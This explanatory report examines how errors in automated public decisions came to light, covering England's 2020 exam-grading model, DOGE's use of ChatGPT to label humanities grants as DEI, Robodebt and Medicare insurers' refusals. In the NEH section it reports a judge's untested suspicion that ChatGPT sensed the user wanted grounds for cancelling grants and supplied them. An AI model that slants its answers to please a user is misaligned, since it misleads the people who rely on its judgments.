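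The protest was quick partly because pupils all over England got their results on the same morning, so anyone with an unexpectedly low grade soon found thousands of others. Pupils could also compare their results with their teachers' grades. A pupil who could show that her teachers gave her an A and the model gave her a C had a stronger complaint than one who only suspected her grade was unfair. The harm was personal, and it was urgent because universities were filling their places that week and a correction in October would have come too late for many.

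Pupils are disappointed by their grades every August, but normally they have sat an exam. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, notes that the usual way of setting grade boundaries also relies on statistics. Few people understand that method, but the public is used to it and accepts it.

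A more practical reason for the quick correction was that exam boards had held the teachers' grades since June, so a complete replacement was ready. If Ofqual had asked schools only for rankings, a reversal would have meant collecting grades during the summer holidays, and the row could easily have lasted weeks.

### Whether the public found the right error

The protesters were right that the model was unfair to individuals. Suppose nobody at a school has got an A* in chemistry for three years, and this year's pupils have GCSE results much like those of earlier groups. The school's past share of A*s is zero, and so is the adjustment for GCSE results, so the model predicts no A*s this year. Unless the national grade boundaries move a long way, nobody in the class gets an A*, however good they are.

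Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 subjects, the model put more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their real result, not counting schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject. Ofqual considers the model about as reliable as ordinary exam marking, in which two examiners can also disagree about a grade. But the tests assumed that schools would rank their pupils correctly, so they give little evidence of how well the model would do with rankings that teachers drew up in lockdown.

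The complaint that the model favoured private schools is only partly right. The proportion of grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019 at private schools, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. But private schools started from a much higher level, so the relative increase was similar at private schools (about 11 per cent) and comprehensives (about 10 per cent). The colleges, which tend to have large classes, had the best case for complaint because their relative increase was less than 2 per cent.

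Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the model's grade reductions were similar across social groups overall, though they were larger for better-off pupils at A and A* and larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. Yet many people also believed that the model marked down poorer pupils more than others. The Office for Statistics Regulation reports that gaps between groups did not widen, and considers the belief that they did to be a key cause of the anger. Averages can hide individual cases, such as a brilliant chemist at a weak school, and newspapers wrote about cases like these.

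Going back to teachers' grades gave all students the advantage that only small classes had had. It also inflated A-level grades more than in any previous year.

| Share of A-level grades | 2019 | Model, 2020 | Teachers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.7% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| A or better | 25.2% | 27.6% | 37.7% |
| B or better | 51.1% | 53.8% | 64.9% |

The final grades were slightly higher still, because pupils kept the better of their two grades. Between 2018 and 2019 the share of grades at A or better had changed by only about one percentage point.

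Much of the teachers' generosity was innocent. Almost all of those Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day, but some pupils have a bad day in a real exam. However, some schools were much more generous than others. The department's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes some that normally had a full range of grades but now submitted nothing below an A. This put pupils with stricter teachers at a disadvantage, the unfairness the model had been meant to prevent.

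The teacher-assessed grades drew much less protest. Pupils with strict teachers could not know what nearby schools had submitted, and pupils given a generous A had no reason to complain. The feedback was one-sided, as it often is at a benefits office. People who had left school in 2019 had to compete with a year group that had much higher grades, but each of them lost only a little. A-level grades did not return to roughly their 2019 level until 2023.

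Nobody can say which set of 2020 grades was more accurate, because there were no exam results to check them against. The reversal may well have been the better choice, since a grade that is too low usually harms a pupil more than one that is too high, and nobody could have repaired the model in time. But the protest was poor evidence that the reversal was better, because people protested only against the errors that hurt them.

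### The warnings before results day

Ministers had already heard most of what the protesters said in August. The House of Commons' *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020) quotes Ofqual's warning on 16 March, before the government cancelled the exams, that moderating teachers' grades fairly would be "challenging, if not impossible". Sir Jon Coles, a former education official who ran a group of 87 schools, raised objections from March to July. Schools Week's *‘It’s too late to do anything’* reports Coles's later evidence that Williamson told him in July he might be right, but it was too late to act. Williamson told the inquiry that he did not recall saying this, according to Tes, and blamed "groupthink" across the UK about the need to standardise grades.

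The Education Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020) on 11 July. Its chair, Robert Halfon, repeated the committee's concerns in an article the day before the results, describing a risk of inaccuracy and of bias against disadvantaged pupils (Halfon, 2020). By then Scotland had already had the same dispute. EdCentral reports that Helen MacNamara, a senior civil servant at the time, told the inquiry she "could not believe" it when England repeated the problem a week later.

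If Williamson did say that it was too late, he was mistaken. The teachers' grades were already in, and he could have chosen them in July as he did in August. The warnings were clear enough but put no pressure on him, because the pupils who would suffer did not yet know who they were, and voters seldom reward a minister for preventing harm. The protest created that pressure and got the decision corrected in four days, 87 days after Ofqual confirmed on 22 May how the model would work.

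Ministers had some excuse. In March officials worried more about teachers being unfair to poor and ethnic-minority pupils than about the model. When Ofqual consulted the public in April, 89 per cent of respondents agreed with the aims of standardising grades, though only 45 per cent of teachers' unions and representative groups did. People can easily agree that grades should mean the same everywhere before they know that their own will fall. The Office for Statistics Regulation similarly criticises the exam regulators' testing, in which they mostly asked people about the process rather than its effects on individuals.

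The second of the two official reviews was gentler than the first. In November 2020 the chair of the Education Committee accused Ofqual of having "buried its head in the sand", and blamed its lack of transparency and independence for missed chances to raise the alarm. The statistics regulator's review, published in March 2021, concludes that the people who built the models acted with integrity and faced an extremely hard task. It also finds that they didn't fully explain the models' limits, sought too little challenge from outside statisticians and checked few individual results before releasing them. Some pupils were bound to get grades far below their teachers' predictions, and the review calls the resulting concern predictable.

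Full details of the model became public only on results day. One reason the review gives is that schools might have changed the grades they submitted if they had known the method. That was a fair reason for secrecy in May, but it no longer applied once the grades were in. Outside statisticians could have used the remaining two months to examine the model. The Office for Statistics Regulation could not have insisted on earlier publication because, as it explained in a statement at the time, public bodies' operational use of models was outside its role.

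When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". The review raises the concern that public bodies will now avoid useful models for fear of a similar backlash. It also notes that the four UK nations used different models in 2020 and all had to reissue grades, which suggests that the task caused the problem more than Ofqual's particular formula did. Ministers had asked for national results close to those of earlier years, and the teachers' grades were far higher. To reach the totals that Ofqual announced on 13 August, human examiners would also have had to lower the teachers' grades by a net 41 steps per 100 grades, counting a drop from A to B as one step.

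## US humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT: a court after thirteen months

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office President Trump had set up to cut spending, had used ChatGPT to label many of the grants as related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Unlike the tariffs and the exam grades, this case certainly involved modern AI. A federal judge, Colleen McMahon, declared the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026, 400 days after most of them took effect.

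### How DOGE chose the grants

The fullest account is McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

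He then looked for reasons to cancel grants that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include a brief explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications. The spreadsheet of answers has about 1,160 rows.

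One grant was for recovering ancient writings attributed to Moses from damaged manuscripts. ChatGPT labelled it DEI because the work would give insight into Jewish thought. Another was for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT's explanation just summarised the project and added "#DEI" at the end, without giving a reason. A third would have paid to digitise old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, which ChatGPT counted as DEI for "sharing valuable cultural heritage", a standard almost any humanities grant would meet.

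ChatGPT's answers on two grants about veterans show a different fault, since the obvious difference between the grants was ethnicity. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, because that one "focuses on veterans".

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but she had no test of it, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. The wording of the question is probably enough to explain most of the bad labels. Nearly any project that mentions a community or a culture relates to DEI a little, and a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish a slight connection from a strong one.

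Fox pasted the explanations into spreadsheets for Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them but saw that some made no sense. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare projects whose explanation showed no link to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent out the cancellation notices under McDonald's name. McDonald had therefore spotted the problem before most of the cancellations went out, but he had no real power to stop them.

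McMahon counted 1,057 grants that were cancelled solely because of a DEI label. DOGE cancelled roughly 400 more without that label because they dated from the Biden years, and spared only about 40 grants in all. A more accurate classifier would have produced fewer absurd labels, but it might not have saved many grants.

### From lawsuit to judgment

Grantees knew at once that they had lost their money, and NEH officials told some of them that DOGE was responsible, but they didn't know how DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel. On 1 May 2025 three scholarly associations sued: the Modern Language Association, the American Historical Association and the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS). The Authors Guild, which represents writers, followed on 12 May with a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. Judge McMahon combined the two cases.

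On 25 July the judge suspended the cancellations and barred the government from spending the grant money on anything else while the case continued. She thought the plaintiffs would probably win their free speech claim. They had not yet shown that DOGE lacked the authority to act, because she had little evidence about DOGE's role and none about ChatGPT.

The government first handed over 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which showed who had chosen the grants or how. McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and allowed discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must produce documents and answer questions. About 3,700 more documents followed, including the first evidence of how Fox had used ChatGPT. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. According to ACLS (2026), the court released two of the main spreadsheets on 6 March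 2026, eleven months after the cancellations.

Some evidence was missing because officials had used the messaging app Signal, and some of their messages were automatically deleted. McMahon criticised this but imposed no penalty. The plaintiffs had enough evidence to win without the messages, and they hadn't proved that anyone meant to hide them from the court.

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds, the first being that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair, who must normally hear the advice of a council of private citizens first. No statute gives DOGE any say, and the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was purely advisory. McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions, but McMahon did not believe him, partly because he couldn't explain why some grants were kept and others cancelled.

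The second ground was free speech. The government may choose its own message, but when it runs a programme to support other people's expression, it may not withdraw a grant because it dislikes the views involved. McMahon found that DOGE had penalised projects for their perceived link to DEI and grants for their association with the Biden administration.

The third was equal protection, which almost never allows the government to treat people differently because of race and requires strong justification for doing so because of religion or sex. Fox's search terms and ChatGPT's explanations explicitly mentioned such traits. One cancelled grant was for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white mob in Louisiana killed Black men. When a lawyer asked Fox why the film counted as DEI, he said, "It's focused on a singular race."

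The government suggested that any bias in the labels came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that officials had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and that the government couldn't name one case in which Fox had disagreed with a DEI label and kept the grant. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the excuse to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for false citations. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that the ruling may help people challenge other AI-assisted grant reviews. However, a district court's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

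### What the grantees got back

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and inform every affected grantee. The government may not cancel the grants again on the same or similar grounds, but it may cancel a grant for a lawful reason specific to it.

The judge did not order immediate payment. Claims for money the government owes under a contract generally have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot decide the constitutional questions in this case, so grantees may need to file a second lawsuit there to collect their money.

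On the day of the ruling the Authors Guild (2026) could not say whether the NEH would pay, and it accused the government of ignoring the July 2025 order. It remains unclear how many grantees have received their money since, or whether the government has appealed. In another case, an appeals court in August 2026 blocked a freeze on thousands of environmental and infrastructure grants but held that agencies can't be forced to pay them out, as Guillén (2026) reported in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*. That holding was discouraging for the NEH grantees. The scholarly associations are appealing McMahon's 2025 dismissal of their claims over the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

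Even full payment would not undo all the harm. Elizabeth Kadetsky's grant was for a year of full-time work on a book about a temple theft, and that year ended a week before the judgment. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because it depended on NEH money.

### Why a court could read the error

The plaintiffs benefited from being organised. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, had received all but $10,000 of his grant and would have had little reason to spend a year in court over the rest. The Authors Guild, which has more than 14,000 members, could bring one case for all the grantees, who had received nearly identical notices within three days.

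Using ChatGPT also left an unusually good record. An official who skims a thousand descriptions and crosses out the ones he dislikes may write nothing down. Fox's spreadsheet had an answer and an explanation in each row, so the plaintiffs could compare the entries on Chinese American veterans and West Texas veterans and ask what the difference was.

The spreadsheet alone could not show how DOGE had used ChatGPT's answers, but Cavanaugh agreed under oath that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep. Fox admitted that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race. Cavanaugh also admitted that the "pressure from the top" Fox had used to hurry McDonald was only a tactic. If software had chosen and cancelled the grants without any staff, the lawyers would have had nobody to question about motives.

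### Legality, reasons and wisdom

American courts readily decide whether officials had the legal right to make a decision. They review whether the officials gave adequate reasons for it, but only within limits, and they mostly leave the question of whether it was wise to elected politicians. In the tariff case, too, the judges never considered whether the formula made sense.

Courts review an agency's reasons mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets them strike down "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. The agency must examine the relevant facts and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice. In June 2025 another federal judge used this test to rule that the cancellation of hundreds of medical research grants was illegal, according to *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* (Waldman, 2025). The Supreme Court later suspended the part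 of his order that restored the grants. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had the deciding vote, thought the judge probably lacked the power to hear that part of the case.

McMahon left the claim about reasons undecided because she could reach her result on other grounds. In her final ruling, she therefore did not apply the legal test best suited to careless chatbot labels. She spends several pages on absurd labels, including one for a whaling museum, but writes that whether a label was correct "did not matter". DOGE cancelled grants because of the labels, and an accurate DEI label would have been just as unlawful a reason.

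The judge also did not decide whether humanities research deserves $100 million of public money. She accepts that a new administration may choose to fund other kinds of scholarship in future, provided it respects the NEH statute and the Constitution. An NEH chair who followed the proper procedure could make very poor funding decisions and still win in court.

### If the AI had written better reasons

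If Fox had given a stronger model the full applications and asked for a careful, separate page on why each grant should end, the free speech and authority grounds would probably still have held. The equal protection ground and the undecided claim about reasons would have been weaker.

On free speech, much depends on what the pages said, because a well-argued page on how a project promotes DEI would be even better evidence that the government had cancelled it for its views. According to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), the NEH's own staff rated a grant for a book about Black and Indigenous farmers "high" because the book discussed racial discrimination and the taking of Indigenous land. That explanation makes far more sense than the one for the Boston Pops, but cancelling the book's grant was still unlawful.

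If the pages had given neutral reasons instead, such as poor value for money, the plaintiffs would have had to prove that these were a pretext. That would have made the case harder, but they could well have won, because they would still have had a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" and a public post in which DOGE promised that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

The authority ground doesn't depend on the quality of the reasons, because DOGE had no power to cancel the grants even for good ones. But better explanations might have persuaded McDonald, who wrote his most damaging email while objecting to ones that made no sense. If he had read 1,400 pages of sensible explanations and agreed with them, the government's claim that he made the decision would have been much more believable. The plaintiffs would then have needed to show that even the chair could not cancel grants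 in this way. McMahon's reading of the statute suggests that he could not, but this is harder to show than that DOGE had no power at all.

Fox would have weakened the equal protection claim more by telling the model not to mention race, religion or sex. His search terms would still have been evidence, but if the final reasons had looked neutral, the plaintiffs might have had to prove a discriminatory purpose behind them, which is usually much harder than pointing to an explicit classification.

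If the government had handed over 1,400 careful explanations, the claim about reasons would have been weakened the most, because individual pages look like individual consideration. In law, only the reasons that officials actually relied on count, so a page written to justify a decision they had already made should not help them, but someone has to find out that it was written afterwards. McMahon ordered more disclosure because the first 27 documents didn't explain how anyone had chosen the grants. If she had received the 1,400 explanations, she might have accepted the record as complete, and Fox's instructions to the model might never have come out.

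Individual reasons would also have made a class action harder. McMahon allowed one because DOGE had put all the grants through a single process without meaningful individual review. If each cancellation had had a different reason, the government could have argued that each grantee needed a separate hearing. Goldstein would then have been suing alone for $10,000, probably less than the case would have cost him.

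## Robodebt and refused insurance claims: errors found one appeal at a time

The humanities grantees were able to sue together, but a welfare recipient who disputes a debt, or a patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home, usually has to appeal alone. A successful appeal corrects one decision without changing the method behind it. Australian tribunal members rejected debts based on Robodebt's income averaging in 431 cases, starting in 2016, but the government kept using the method until November 2019. In the United States, private insurers that run Medicare plans refused 4.1 million requests for treatment in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed about one refusal in nine, and nobody knows how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

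Robodebt was simple automation. Some of the American insurers use AI, but they and their critics disagree about how far it decides cases.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian unemployment benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as unreported income.

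Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, which is A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, truthfully reports this every fortnight, and gets a benefit of A$500. In a simplified version of the income test, the first A$100 of fortnightly income doesn't count, and every dollar above that cuts the benefit by 50 cents. Averaging gives her an income of

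26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

for the whole year, including the months when she had no job. On that income her benefit should have been lower by

0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

Over the 13 fortnights in which she drew benefits, this adds up to a debt of A$5,850. She owes nothing.

Some of the debts were real. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and some people who got debt notices had under-reported their income. But casual and seasonal workers are among the most likely to move on and off benefits, and their pay in any one fortnight may be very different from their average.

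Recipients had to prove the figures in the notices wrong, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. Some couldn't respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The agency was supposed to exclude or help vulnerable people, but it inconsistently applied the markers used to identify them, and the markers often lapsed.

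The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). A press statement from the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The larger figure presumably includes people who received a false debt notice but never paid.

### Why 431 tribunal decisions did not stop it

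People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. According to the royal commission's count, reported in the Canberra Times, the tribunal was not satisfied in 431 cases that a debt was accurate, because the department had calculated it by averaging. In another 114 cases, it accepted averaging in the circumstances. The department lost 79 per cent of these cases but kept sending out debts calculated the same way.

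Most of these decisions came from the tribunal's first tier, which heard welfare cases in private and generally did not publish its rulings. A recipient had no way to learn that someone else had already won with the same argument. Each ruling also settled only one person's debt, because it set no precedent that the department or other tribunal members had to follow.

The department could have appealed its defeats to the second tier, where hearings were normally public and the tribunal published its reasons, but it chose to accept them. It gave up a few hundred debts this way, while an appeal would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme. The department lost most of the 545 decisions, but there was only one decision for about every 700 people from whom the government wrongly recovered money, so these losses cost it little.

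### Legal advice and the Federal Court

Officials had also heard about the problem from their own lawyers. In late 2014, before the pilot began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later nevertheless said the law did not need to change. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

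The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, harshly criticised the ministers involved. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes some of its findings. Scott Morrison, social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister, testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The commission rejected this as untrue. It also found that Stuart Robert, a later minister, had defended the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right". Morrison has rejected the findings against him, and Robert told the commission that as a minister he had to support government policy in public.

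The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined Robodebt in 2017 but did not say whether it was lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the Information Commissioner and the lawyers among the checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing. The government had already counted Robodebt's savings in its budget, so admitting the error would have been expensive as well as embarrassing.

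Litigation in the Federal Court ended Robodebt. In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a case for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The agency then wiped her debt, which could have ended the case without a ruling, so the lawyers brought a second one for Deanna Amato. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped raising such debts on 19 November and conceded Amato's case eight days later.

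Like each of the tribunal's decisions, the court's ruling applied the law to only one person's debt. But the ruling was public, the department could not ignore the court's view of the law, and hundreds of thousands of other debts had the same defect.

The government settled a class action in 2020. The New Daily values the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. A new government set up a royal commission in August 2022, as it had promised during its election campaign. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and they contained much that the claimants had not known when they settled. The claimants reopened their case, and in September 2025, more than ten years after the pilot, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in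 compensation, more than four times the original amount.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant used automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. These checks could treat any deposit as income, even a temporary loan, and the number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. The High Court declared the rules behind the checks unconstitutional in January 2025, 18 months after a think tank sued, but the government appealed and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in August 2026, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

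### Refusals by Medicare insurers

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Members can choose traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for treatment directly, or a Medicare Advantage plan, in which it pays a private insurer to cover them. Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. This can prevent needless treatment, but it can also delay or block treatment patients need.

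The newest national figures are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. Insurers refused 7.7 per cent of requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, up from 7.5 per cent in 2019, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with about 3.6 million refusals never appealed.

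These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved. Insurers also don't report results by type of treatment, so a plan could refuse most requests for nursing-home care and hide this among millions of routine approvals. The government began collecting more detailed data in a pilot this year.

The results of appeals vary widely between insurers. At Kaiser, members appealed 1.6 per cent of refusals and won 51 per cent of the appeals. Centene overturned 95.5 per cent of the refusals that its members appealed. These figures can't show whether Centene's original decisions were much worse than Kaiser's.

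### Why the success rate of appeals is not the error rate

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, and patients appeal 10 of the refusals and win 8. Assume for now that every appeal reaches the right result. Then 8 refusals were wrong, 2 were right, and nobody has checked the other 990. The total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 8 to 998.

More generally, let a be the share of refusals that people appeal and v the share of appeals that succeed. The share of refusals that were wrong is at least

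a × v

and at most

a × v + (1 − a)

The gap between the two bounds is 1 − a, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. A higher success rate, v, raises both bounds slightly but does not narrow the gap. With KFF's figures, a is 0.115 and v is 0.807, so between 9 and 98 per cent of refusals in 2024 were wrong.

Patients don't choose at random which refusals to appeal, so the appealed cases may not resemble the rest, and we can't infer that about 80 per cent of all refusals are wrong. Two imaginary insurers show how much this matters.

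| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong refusals appealed | 8 (8%) | 8 (1%) |
| Right refusals appealed | 2 (0.2%) | 2 (1%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |

Insurer B makes eight times as many wrong refusals as insurer A, yet their appeals look identical. A's members mostly appeal when they have a good case, perhaps because their doctors tell them when an appeal is worthwhile. B's members appeal more or less by chance, depending on whether a relative has time to fill in the forms. Real patients are probably somewhere in between, and some with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal.

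Even the minimum of 8 depends on why insurers reverse refusals. KFF points out that an insurer may overturn a refusal because the original request lacked a required document. In those cases, the first decision was correct on the evidence available.

Robodebt's 79 per cent has the same weakness when used to estimate how many debts were false. This matters less for Robodebt, because the averaged debts all relied on the same calculation and one well-reasoned ruling was enough to show what was wrong with it. But when an insurer refuses treatment for thousands of different medical reasons, a ruling on one patient's broken hip is little help in deciding whether another patient was wrongly refused treatment for a stroke.

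Computer scientists call a broader version of this difficulty the selective labels problem. An insurer that refuses an operation never finds out whether it would have helped, just as the personnel manager never sees rejected candidates at work.

The gap can carry over into AI trained on past decisions. If the insurer with 1,000 refusals corrected its records only after successful appeals and then trained a model on them, the training data would contain 8 corrections. The model would learn from the 990 unchallenged refusals as if they were all correct. If it repeated any mistakes in those refusals, a test against the same records would count them as correct.

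### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known lawsuit over algorithmic refusals of insurance claims concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The program belongs to naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. nH Predict compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients.

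Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, tells the story in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken's estate and others sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, hoping to represent everyone in the same position.

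The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the program's predictions, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. It also alleges that the company knew the program had a 90 per cent error rate, but this figure is only the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of challenged refusals that were reversed. By the same reasoning, insurers A and B would both have an error rate of 80 per cent.

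The plaintiffs' other well-known figure is that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. It comes from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act plans, which are a different market and are sold mostly to people under 65. KFF's figure for Medicare Advantage is more than fifty times as high, but it covers every kind of treatment, and people who have just left hospital may well appeal less often.

The same confusion appears outside the lawsuit. In June 2026, 31 House Democrats cited a 2018 government report in a letter to the agency that runs Medicare. Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* says the report found that 75 per cent of refused requests were overturned on appeal. That figure covers only the refusals that patients and doctors appealed, which were about 1 per cent of all refusals.

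UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. A spokesperson quoted in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues) says the tool helps families and care providers plan what support a patient will need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on, but he let two contract claims proceed (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs say a program made them.

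Patients must normally go through every level of Medicare's appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them, partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth sent new refusals to patients who won appeals and paid the few claims that came close to a final ruling. At this stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true. If they are, then much as with Robodebt, the most persistent people got their money and there was never a binding ruling on the method.

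In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase may reflect wrongful refusals, but it could also mean that the company had been approving too much before. The order leaves open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions at all.

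UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the program's source code, its data or the medical guidelines behind it, because the remaining claims are about a broken promise. The plaintiffs could therefore win without anyone measuring how often nH Predict was wrong. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for them to ask the court to certify the class. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's cover ended. Money can't restore the health of patients who went without care, though it can compensate families who paid for care themselves.

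### Wrong approvals and the WISeR trial

Appeals can reveal wrong refusals but not wrong approvals. Whoever pays for a wrong approval has a reason to complain, but has to find the error first. In October 2026, Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had approved improper claims (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). These employers fund their own health plans and pay UnitedHealth to run them, so a wrong approval costs them money. The court has not yet tested their allegations.

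Taxpayers bear most of the cost of traditional Medicare. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, rarely required prior authorisation there until 1 January 2026, when it began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests using AI, and a human clinician must review every refusal.

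CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* explains that they lose the payment if the patient wins an appeal, but they keep it if nobody challenges a wrong refusal. Low scores for speed and accuracy reduce a company's payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to CMS records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency.

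Most of the early problems were easy to see, and CMS noticed them within weeks. On 6 February it told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Three weeks later it complained that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, cited by Hanson, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two.

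Innovaccer, the contractor in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was fully functional. Some of those approvals were probably for treatments that WISeR was meant to stop, but no patient would have appealed an approval. Doctors did complain to Innovaccer about delays and poor communication.

EFF's records show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. In March CMS asked Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". A high refusal rate could reflect careless reviewing or a great deal of waste, and the letters don't establish whether any patient lost treatment they needed.

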